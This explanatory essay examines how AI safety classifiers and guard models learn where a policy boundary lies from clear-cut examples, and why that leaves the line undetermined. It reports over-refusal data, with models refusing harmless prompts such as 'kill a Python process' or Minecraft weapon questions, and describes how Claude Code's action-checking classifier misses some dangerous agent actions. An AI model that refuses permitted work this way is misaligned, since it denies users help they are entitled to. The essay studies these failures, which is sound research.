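# Learning where a safety boundary lies from examples that sit far from it

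## What does a safety classifier learn from?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts cases into allowed and forbidden. A case may be a user's question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a command that an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) is about to run on its user's computer. Developers usually collect examples, label each one allowed or forbidden, and train a model to reproduce the labels and extend them to new cases, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. This kind of label, called a verdict label, records which side of the line a case falls on but not how clear the case is.

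The policy's boundary is the division between allowed and forbidden cases that a company's policy implies. The learned boundary is the division the classifier acquires through training. The classifier errs wherever the two differ, either by blocking an allowed case (a false positive) or by letting a forbidden one through (a false negative). A case's distance from the policy's boundary is how much would have to change in what is requested or done before the correct label changed. A case is borderline if a small change would be enough.

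### Three kinds of system

Many developers use a separate program, called a guard model, to label another model's prompts, answers or actions as safe or unsafe. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one version that reads a prompt or a finished answer and writes a verdict, and another that checks an answer piece by piece as the main model produces it.

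A chatbot can also refuse harmful prompts without a guard if its developers have trained it to. They mix harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and train the model to imitate all of it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training pairs is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examined a public set of refusals and found that most open with a stock apology and then explain what is wrong with the request.

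OpenAI long trained its models this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a binary boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper illustrates this with two requests for the same electrical figures, which are needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Since GPT-5, the company has rewarded its models for answers that are both safe and helpful, rather than for deciding correctly whether to refuse.

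The most recent of these systems checks an AI agent's actions on a computer before they are carried out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier makes the decision instead, based on the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for the Codex coding agent, in which a second agent decides whether to allow any action that would go outside the sandbox (the files and network connections that the main agent may use freely).

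Both of these filters are language models that follow written criteria, so they depend less on labelled examples than a guard model like Qwen3Guard does. Examples still matter for testing and tuning. Anthropic, for instance, used a collection of dangerous actions from real sessions to adjust how cautious its filter is.

### From a written policy to a blocked request

The Qwen Team started with a written policy of nine categories, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its instructions). The policy describes what falls under each category in a sentence or two.

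The team next collected 1.19 million examples, roughly two fifths prompts and three fifths answers. People supplied some, and language models generated others from seed prompts and keywords, such as "TNT" for requests about explosives. Safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe answers, so the team got those from base models, which have not yet had that training. It also generated pairs of prompts that share a sentence frame, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat an innocent verb as a warning sign. Such a pair may well keep the classifier from reacting to the word "make", but its two prompts are about as far apart in harmfulness as two requests can be.

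The team relied heavily on other models for labels. Several versions of Qwen voted on the unlabelled examples, and the vote scored above 0.9 on F1 when the team checked it against human labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that were unsafe with the share of unsafe cases that were flagged. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most guard models still learn to choose between safe and unsafe under one fixed policy.

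Training then adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The proportions of the mix matter here, as well as the examples themselves. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples, from a starting point of equal parts safe and unsafe, made the model more permissive, and certain borderline test cases moved from unsafe to safe. (A later passage of the same report attributes the opposite effect to extra safe examples, so the direction is in some doubt. That the mix moves borderline verdicts is not.)

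The last step turns a score into a decision. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" first computes a raw score, $z$, for each of the two words. Ding and colleagues convert the two scores into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The system blocks the case if the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold, $t$. Suppose the score for "unsafe" is one point higher than the score for "safe". The probability is then 0.73, so the system blocks the case at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The same trained model can therefore be strict or lenient, depending on the threshold someone picks after training.

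### Counting the errors

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of allowed cases it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of forbidden cases it lets through. Anthropic published both rates for the Claude Code filter, using 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and assume that the 10,000 calls were harmless.

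| | Filter allowed | Filter blocked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 9,960 | 40 (false positives) | 0.4% false positives |
| 52 dangerous actions | about 9 (false negatives) | about 43 | 17% false negatives |

The rates have denominators of very different sizes. The 17% rate is imprecise because it comes from only nine misses out of 52, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 9% to 30%.

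Lowering one of the two rates also tends to raise the other. Anthropic's filter runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever the quick check flags. On its own, the quick check missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the review removed nearly all of those false positives but let more dangerous actions through.

A threshold sets the same trade-off in a classifier that produces a score. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two methods to choose the threshold. One maximises the Youden index, which minimises the sum of the two error rates. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so that the classifier misses none of them. That guarantee covers only the examples already in the collection, and a single harmful example with an unusually low score can lower the threshold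 so far that the classifier flags much more harmless content. Google lets developers who use its Gemini models choose for themselves. According to its *Safety settings*, they can block content with a high probability of being unsafe, extend the block to medium or low probability, or leave the extra filter off, which is the default for recent models.

Neither rate shows which cases the filter gets wrong. A filter that wrongly blocks 40 ambiguous deletions has the same false positive rate as one that wrongly blocks 40 routine test runs, though most users would find the second much harder to excuse. The choice of test cases matters for the same reason. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers stopped 143 of the commands and the filter stopped 937, so their false negative rates were 86%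 and 11%. This is strong evidence that people click through such prompts, but much weaker evidence about borderline commands, because the study planted only clearly dangerous ones.

### What a verdict label leaves out

One person asks where to park to deter car thieves. Another asks which methods car thieves use most. A third asks for instructions for getting past the immobiliser on a neighbour's car. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may give a broad overview of commonly known criminal tactics but no working guidance. An annotator who applies this policy with two labels would mark the first two requests as allowed and the third as forbidden.

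The two allowed questions have the same label in the training data, but the one about thieves' methods is closer to the boundary. Asking for those methods in usable detail would change the correct label, while the parking question would have to become a different question altogether. OpenAI's earlier policy called for refusal when a prompt too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing, so it might well have forbidden the question about methods along with the immobiliser request. The label would then not have shown that the question about methods was only just forbidden.

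The loss is easy to write down. Let $h(x)$ be the harmfulness of a case $x$ and $c$ the level at which the policy draws its line. The verdict label is

$$y(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (forbidden)} & \text{if } h(x) \ge c \\ 0 \text{ (allowed)} & \text{if } h(x) < c \end{cases}$$

and the quantity $h(x) - c$, which would tell a borderline case from a clear one, drops out. If the policy's line stood at 50 on a scale of 100, requests at 2, 45 and 95 would receive the labels 0, 0 and 1. So would requests at 2, 5 and 95.

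This matters because the classifier usually has little other information about the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) describes how developers build traditional safety classifiers. They curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy they have already written, then train the classifier on those examples. The classifier never sees the policy itself, so it has to learn from what the unsafe examples have in common and what sets them apart from the safe ones. If the policy changes, developers have to retrain the classifier. OpenAI had a reason to stress these drawbacks, because it was introducing a competing model that reads the policy with each case, but its description fits the pipeline above.

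Some guard models do receive a version of the policy. Qwen3Guard's instructions include its categories and safety rules alongside the conversation it has to judge. But a sentence or two per category leaves much of the boundary unstated, and the model has to learn the rest from examples. This is presumably why changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples could shift Qwen3Guard's borderline verdicts.

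### Three meanings of distance

People who work on these systems use "distance" for at least three different quantities, which can differ widely for the same question. "How do I blow up a balloon?" is far from the boundary in harmfulness because it is clearly allowed, but in wording it is only one word away from "How do I blow up a house?" In the model's own classification, it can even fall on the forbidden side. Kim and Kim trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary refusals, and it refused both requests. When they removed the stock apologies from the training responses but kept the explanations, the model gave instructions for the balloon and still warned against blowing up the house.

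Distance from a safety boundary means distance in harmfulness. A classifier's score is available for every case but doesn't measure this distance, because it expresses how likely the classifier considers a case to be unsafe rather than how harmful the case is. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for probability and severity, and warns that either can be high while the other is low. For example, "The robot punched me" might receive a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," although many readers would consider the slashing more severe. In the document's sample output, a blocked answer has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43.

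*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that their confidence scores tended to be higher than their accuracy justified, so a score of 0.99 from such a model is poor evidence that a case is clear.

Ding and colleagues ran a harder test of the score by moving the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. Annotators sorted prompts into five tiers of severity, and the researchers counted as unsafe either everything above the lowest tier (a strict policy) or only the top two tiers (a loose one). Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 out of 100 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each. Some of that fall is expected, since F1 tends to drop as unsafe cases become rarer, and the share of unsafe prompts falls from half under the strict policy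 to a quarter under the loose one. But a model that the same researchers had trained on severity scores lost less than six points on the same prompts, so much of the difference probably comes from what Qwen3Guard's score measures.

Similar wording can also lead to over-refusal, a language model's refusal of requests it should answer, and here refusal training seems to be directly responsible. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harm from harmful training prompts while keeping the rest. A request for help with breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then paraphrased the harmless versions more and more loosely. Before refusal training, their Llama 3 model refused fewer than 4% of the harmless requests. After training on a mix of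 refusals and ordinary answers, it refused 71% of those closest to the original wording and 45% of the loosest paraphrases.

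## Why do clear-cut examples leave the line undetermined?

Over-refusal can arise even when every training label is correct. An example with a single number per request is enough to show how.

### One scale and one line

Suppose harmfulness runs from 0 to 100 and the policy forbids requests at 70 or above. The developers collect only clear-cut examples, with those labeled safe at 20 or below and those labeled unsafe at 80 or above. To make the task as easy as possible, suppose the classifier also receives the exact harmfulness of each request and only has to learn the threshold at which to start blocking.

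A threshold of 25 sorts all the training examples correctly, and so does a threshold of 50, 70 or 79. Researchers call the set of rules that agree with every training example the version space. The term comes from Tom Mitchell, who explains it in the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* of his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). In this case, the version space is every threshold above 20 and up to 80, a gap of 60 points. Another million examples from the two ends of the scale would not narrow the gap. A stricter company, with its line at 30, would have given all these examples the same labels, so no learning method could use them to tell the two policies apart.

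A common choice is the threshold with the largest classification margin, which here is 50, 30 points from the nearest training example on either side. The classifier then makes no errors on the training examples or on a held-back test set drawn from the same clear-cut collection, but it wrongly blocks everything from 50 up to 70. At the stricter company, the same classifier would wrongly let through everything from 30 up to 50.

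How much this matters depends on the traffic. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, measures the distance between two thresholds by the probability that a case falls between them. If $w^*$ is the policy's line and $w$ is the learned one, the error rate is

$$\text{error}(w) = P\big(\min(w, w^*) \le x < \max(w, w^*)\big)$$

where $x$ is the harmfulness of a request drawn from real traffic. If 8% of requests fall between 50 and 70, the classifier wrongly blocks 8% of requests, or 80,000 a day for a service that receives a million. If only 0.1% fall there, it wrongly blocks 1,000 a day, and few users would ever notice. The 20-point gap between the two lines is the same in both cases.

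The version space also shows which cases the examples have settled and which they have left open. Mitchell points out that when every surviving rule gives the same answer for a new case, the learner can classify it as confidently as if it had already found the correct rule. Requests at 10 and 95 are settled, while a request at 60 is not. This confidence is justified only if the labels contain no errors and the correct rule was among the original candidates. If an annotator mistakenly marked a request at 75 as safe, the surviving thresholds would run from 75 to 80 and exclude the correct one.

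### Why training tends towards the middle

The labels are consistent with both 50 and 70, so the choice must come from the learning method. A support vector machine, a type of classifier that was popular before deep learning, is designed to find the largest margin. Ordinary neural network training doesn't explicitly maximize the margin, but it can still move the boundary towards a larger one.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed the simplest version of that training. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Their model computes a score $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ from the features $\mathbf{x}$ of a case and the weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The usual loss for one example is

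$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}}\right)$$

When some linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, this loss never reaches its minimum, because larger weights always reduce it a little further. The weights therefore grow without limit. Their direction, which determines where the boundary lies, does settle down. Soudry and colleagues proved that it converges to the direction of

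$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \|\mathbf{w}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_n \ge 1 \text{ for every example } n$$

and this is the support vector machine's solution.

An example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score moves further to the correct side. Suppose the boundary is at 50 and, at some point in training, the safe case at 20 has a score of 3 on the correct side and the safe case at 0 has a score of 5. The first then pulls about $e^{2}$, or 7, times as hard as the second. Once the weights have tripled, the scores are 9 and 15 and the ratio is $e^{6}$, or about 400. In the end, only the examples nearest the gap influence where the boundary goes. These are the most borderline cases in the collection, but in a clear-cut collection they are still far from the policy's line.

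The proof requires linearly separable classes, a loss with an exponential tail like the one above, small steps, and training that continues long past the point where the model makes no errors. Even then convergence is very slow, since the distance to the limit shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps would take roughly a million steps in total.

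The result also covers only boundaries that pass through the origin. The standard workaround is to add a constant feature, but the quantity that training minimises then includes the constant's weight, so the limit can depend on how the developers code the scale. With harmfulness coded from 0 to 100, the limit in the example is still 50. If the developers instead counted from 30 in units of ten, so that 20 became −1 and 80 became 5, the same calculation would put the limit at 40, even though the examples, labels and policy were unchanged.

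For large neural networks the theory is less complete. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine-learning research should be done, notes that Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It also notes that they saw margins widen during training on two standard image collections. The evidence on Adam, an optimiser often used for language models, is mixed. Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million passes over a small data set and it did not reach the maximum-margin boundary, though later work has proved that it has similar biases.

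A guard model made by briefly fine-tuning a language model on labelled prompts meets few of these conditions, so there is no reason to expect its boundary to sit exactly halfway between the two classes of examples. When several rules fit the labels, the one the model learns depends on the optimiser, how the features are encoded, how long training lasts and what the model learned before.

Much of the literature treats the preference for wide margins as an advantage. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why models with far more weights than examples still do well on new cases, since a wide margin comes with a mathematical guarantee about future errors. That guarantee applies to new cases from the same source as the training examples. If the source contains nothing between 20 and 80, the guarantee can hold even if the classifier gets every request from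 50 to 70 wrong.

### When the direction is open too

A classifier has to estimate a real request's harmfulness from thousands of features of the text, and several of them may separate clear-cut examples equally well. The labels then don't determine which way the boundary runs or how far along the harmfulness scale it lies.

Add one feature to the example. Let $h$ be harmfulness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $a$ be 1 if the request contains an alarming word such as "kill" or "bomb" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose all the clear-cut unsafe examples contain such a word and none of the safe ones do. The closest pair of opposite examples is then a safe case with $h = 0.2$ and $a = 0$, and an unsafe case with $h = 0.8$ and $a = 1$. A boundary that used harmfulness alone would have a margin of 0.30. One that used the word alone would have a margin of 0.50, and the best combination of the two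 has a margin of 0.58. That combination blocks a request when

$$0.6\,(h - 0.5) + (a - 0.5) \ge 0$$

The classifier now gives the word more weight than the harm, and its training error is still zero. "How do I kill a Python process?", with $h$ at 0.05, scores 0.23 and is blocked. A dangerous request in bland wording, with $h$ at 0.9, scores −0.26 and gets through, as would a bland request with the highest possible $h$. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to block the bland dangerous request also blocks the question about Python.

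The learned boundary depends on how large each feature is inside the model. If harmfulness ran from 0 to 100 while the word still counted as 0 or 1, the boundary would depend almost entirely on harmfulness. Developers of neural networks don't set these sizes directly, so they can't easily tell in advance which kind of boundary they will get.

Training can favour a misleading feature even when the true feature fits every example, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They built a data set in which one feature always matched the label. A second matched it in only 90% of training cases but had values ten times as large, and 298 more features were pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified them all correctly. On new cases, where the second feature matched the label only 10% of the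 time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. The model had relied mainly on the larger feature and had used the noise to memorise the training cases where that feature failed. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution behaves this way whenever the misleading feature is large enough and fails rarely enough, and there are enough noise features.

As a remedy, they also tried changing the loss to penalise very large scores and push all examples towards the same margin. On online comments labelled toxic or not, where mentions of certain identities act as a misleading cue, standard training got 60.1% of cases right in the group where it did worst. The altered losses reached between 67.8% and 69.9%. This is a real gain on a task close to content moderation, though the models still got about three in ten cases in the worst group wrong. Equal margins also don't show where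 between 20 and 80 the line should go in the one-dimensional problem.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual tests but fails under other conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position. Counting white pixels would have fitted the training labels equally well, since the moons were smaller, and so would recognising the shapes, which is what a person would have meant by the task. Geirhos and colleagues add that much larger data sets still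 allow shortcuts, because they contain the same accidental regularities.

An alarming word is more plausibly relevant to harm than a star's position is to its shape. Judging by such words gives the right answer most of the time, so this shortcut is harder to spot.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-back data from the training source. They trained models for medical imaging, language and other tasks several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its examples. The models scored about equally on ordinary tests but differed on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. If the training data had positively favoured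 a shortcut, the models would have made much the same mistakes. This suggests a simple check for a safety classifier, in which developers train it several times with different seeds and look at the requests on which the copies disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the copies could share the same shortcut.

### Signs of this in language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about harm before anyone trains them to refuse, which should make sensible rules easier for them to learn than silly ones. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the toy examples carry over to them, but two experiments suggest that this earlier training helps less than one might hope.

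Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ranked more than 70,000 words by how far each shifted a small Qwen model's internal state towards refusal. They took the top ten words from one such ranking, mostly sexual and violent terms, and added them one at a time to the end of 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they added a neutral word. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the result doesn't show that it refused purely by reflex. A person might also hesitate over a prompt that ends in a stray violent term.

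In the second experiment, Xue and colleagues varied the harmless part of the training mix and tested Llama 3 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Before refusal training, the model refused 17% of them. After training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the mix, it refused 99.85%. After training with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful prompts instead, it refused 59%. In this comparison, a small number of nearby examples limited over-refusal far more than thousands of distant ones.

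The experiment probably overstates what distant examples do in a carefully built system. The model trained on ordinary instructions also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which looks more like a general collapse into refusing than a misplaced line. The nearby examples, meanwhile, raised the share of harmful prompts that got past the model from 1.4% to 8% on one collection.

### How many labels it takes

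Suppose the developers can pick any request on the single scale and ask an annotator for the correct verdict. The quickest way to find the line is to ask about the middle of the gap, keep the half that must contain the line, and repeat.

| Label | Harmfulness of the case | Verdict | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | allowed | 50 to 80 (30 points) |
| 2 | 65 | allowed | 65 to 80 (15 points) |
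| 3 | 72.5 | forbidden | 65 to 72.5 (7.5 points) |
| 4 | 68.75 | allowed | 68.75 to 72.5 (3.75 points) |
| 5 | 70.63 | forbidden | 68.75 to 70.63 (1.88 points) |
| 6 | 69.69 | allowed | 69.69 to 70.63 (0.94 points) |

Six labels reduce a gap of 60 points to less than one. (An annotator who could report that the case at 20 was 50 points below the line would need only one label.)

Now suppose the developers label requests at random, with every level of harmfulness equally likely. After $n$ labels, the nearest labelled case on each side is on average about $100/(n+1)$ points from the line, so the gap is about $200/(n+1)$ points wide. Narrowing the gap to one point takes about 200 labels. Most of those labels are wasted because they fall on parts of the scale where the verdict was already clear.

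According to Dasgupta, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ is generally proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ with random labelling and to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with repeated halving. Ignoring constants, an error rate of 1% takes about 100 random labels or 7 chosen ones, and an error rate of 0.1% takes about 1,000 or 10. Choosing which cases to label in this way is called active learning.

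The logarithmic rate depends on strong assumptions. A single threshold has to be consistent with every verdict, and the developers need a large pool of unlabelled requests to choose from, about as many as random labelling would have used. The annotator also has to be right every time. If the annotator wrongly called the request at 65 forbidden, the search would continue between 50 and 65 and end just below 65, and no later label could correct the error. The requests that halving selects become steadily harder to judge, so the annotator becomes more likely to make such an error as the search continues.

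The advantage can also disappear when the boundary has a different shape. Dasgupta considers a policy that forbids only a narrow interval in the middle of the scale and allows everything on both sides. In practice, the interval might be a single dangerous procedure within an otherwise harmless subject. Each "allowed" label rules out only the intervals that contain that case, so the learner can't halve the remaining possibilities until someone finds a forbidden case. If one request in a thousand is forbidden, finding one takes about a thousand random labels. The same problem arises with straight boundaries when there are two features instead of one.

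A blatant case from inside the forbidden region gives the search a starting point, after which halving works again. Distant examples are therefore good to label first, but they are not enough on their own.

### Why people start with the clear cases

A teacher who already knows where the line is can show it with two examples. *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of lecture slides, compares this with two other ways of learning a threshold. After $n$ labels, the error is about $1/n$ with random examples and $1/2^n$ when the learner chooses the examples. If harmfulness is scored in whole numbers and requests are forbidden from 70 up, the teacher's two examples are an allowed request at 69 and a forbidden one at 70, since 70 is the only threshold that fits both.

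A minimal teaching set is the smallest set of examples that rules out every rule in a family except the correct one. The family's teaching dimension is the size of that set for the rule that needs the most examples. For thresholds, the teaching dimension is two, and both examples lie right next to the line.

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 paid volunteers on a university campus to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each volunteer first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and marked each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then showed cards to the robot, which was not actually learning, one at a time and tried to use as few as they could. Twenty volunteers began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. None began at or near their own dividing line,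 and most said they wanted to start with clear examples. On average they used about eight cards, though two would have been enough for a learner that used only position on the ruler.

Khan and colleagues argue that starting with the extremes makes sense if the learner doesn't yet know which feature matters. They model a learner that picks at random among all the one-feature rules consistent with the examples so far. A teacher then has two aims, to rule out the irrelevant features and to locate the threshold on the relevant one. With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best first pair of examples is at $a$ and $1 - a$, where

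$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}$$

and $c$ measures how many rules based on irrelevant features still survive. If there are no irrelevant features, $c$ is 0 and $a$ is 0.5, so the teacher should start at the line. With ten features in all, $a$ is 0.94 on average, and with a hundred it is 0.99.

As the lesson continues, fewer irrelevant features match the labels by chance, so $c$ shrinks and the best examples move towards the middle. With a hundred features, the formulas give about 0.77 and 0.23 for the fourth pair and about 0.52 and 0.48 for the eighth. Many volunteers also started at the extremes and worked towards the middle. A safety data set of only clear-cut cases resembles the first few cards of such a lesson.

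The argument also assumes that the irrelevant features vary independently of the label. Such a feature has only about a 3% chance of perfectly separating four allowed examples from four forbidden ones. But an alarming word tends to accompany real harm, and it appears most reliably in the most blatant examples. Extreme cases therefore do little to rule out the word as the basis for the label, however many the developers collect. To rule it out, they need harmless requests that contain the word and harmful ones that don't.

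The study makes it plausible that anyone asked for examples of forbidden requests, without further guidance, will think of the blatant ones first. But it involved 31 people working with photographs, which is too little to conclude that safety teams choose examples in the same way.

### When distant examples are enough

Distant examples are enough whenever almost no real traffic falls between the policy's boundary and the learned one, as in the example where only 0.1% of requests did. A spam filter for a small internal tool, for instance, might never receive a message near its boundary. Distant examples are also enough if the policy allows either verdict for cases between the two boundaries.

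Clear-cut examples can supply most of the labels needed in a third situation, where the classifier already ranks requests correctly by harmfulness and only the threshold is wrong. The developers can then label a handful of borderline requests and move the threshold from 50 to about 70, without retraining the model. If the ranking itself depends on alarming words, as in the example with two features, no threshold will fix it.

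Traffic in the gap can also increase. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests from the general public might block far more once a hospital or a security firm adopts the product, because its staff ask legitimate questions much closer to the line. If the learned boundary is too lenient, the error itself may attract traffic, since people who want forbidden answers can try different wordings until one gets through, and then have reason to keep using it and share it.

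## Do errors gather near the line?

If training on clear-cut examples doesn't determine where the line is, a safety classifier should rarely err on plainly harmful or plainly harmless cases and should often err on borderline ones. Verdict labels don't record which cases are borderline, so researchers testing this rely on substitutes, such as how alarming a prompt sounds, how severe annotators judge it to be, or how many existing models refuse it. The results depend a good deal on which substitute they use.

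### What the public collections contain

Most of what outsiders know about public safety collections comes from people who have looked through them. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe seven collections, including the widely used AdvBench and HarmBench, as mostly straightforward and openly unsafe instructions. They credit BeaverTails and several others with subtler forms of harm but consider their harmless examples too easy. These are overall impressions rather than counts, and they come from a team introducing a competing collection. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found that openly alarming phrases were unusually common, which supports the description of those two collections.

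AdvBench and HarmBench are test sets, so they show more about how developers evaluate their models than about how they train them. Training sets for commercial models are mostly private. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier public collections of harmless questions that sound alarming contained only test questions, with no model answers to train on. It adds that WildGuardMix, a broader public collection, focuses on detecting harmful content rather than on over-refusal.

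A few collections grade their harmful examples by severity. The test set for *BingoGuard* (2025), a guard model trained on severity levels, has 128 examples at the lowest harmful level, 302 and 299 at the next two, and 259 at the highest. The level nearest the line makes up 13% of the harmful examples, but the researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common mild violations are in practice. The grading also covers only the harmful side of the line, because a nearly forbidden question and a question about the weather would both count as level 0, the safe level.

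### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, another places violence in a video game, and another asks for private details about fictional characters. The researchers then changed the questions just enough to make them clearly unsafe, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The resulting 200 unsafe questions help identify any model that does well on the harmless ones simply by answering everything.

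Three of the researchers sorted the models' responses by hand. They counted a response as a partial refusal if it contained both an objection to the question and an answer to it. They ran two of the models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety (a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message).

| Model | Harmless questions refused (fully + partly) | Unsafe questions refused (fully + partly) |
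|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that place something violent in a safe context, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 questions in all, and 13 of them asked for private details about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of these failures to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta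 hadn't published the data.

These errors are far from the policy's line. A request about building a weapon in Minecraft is clearly harmless, and the unsafe counterparts are clearly harmful, so the two are similar only in wording. XSTest therefore supports the earlier example with two features, where the classifier gave an alarming word more weight than the harm itself. It is much weaker evidence that models put the threshold in the wrong place on a scale of harmfulness.

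XSTest also became easy quite quickly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), who set out to build a harder and much larger test in *OR-Bench*, report that by 2024 Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly.

### Eighty thousand rewritten prompts

Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a language model with relatively few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had it turn each prompt into five that were harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. A prompt about killing a person might become a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each result was harmless. A prompt they voted against could still qualify if another model's answer to it was safe.

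About 80,000 prompts passed. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a subset of about 1,000, drawn from the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts tests whether a model that rarely refuses is simply answering everything.

The 32 models, released in 2023 and 2024, differed widely on the hard subset. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of it, Claude 3 Opus 91.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8%. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0%, Llama 3 70B 37.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%. GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Refusals rose among Google's models, from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these models also became significantly better at refusing harmful prompts. Over-refusal fell in most families, though not steadily.

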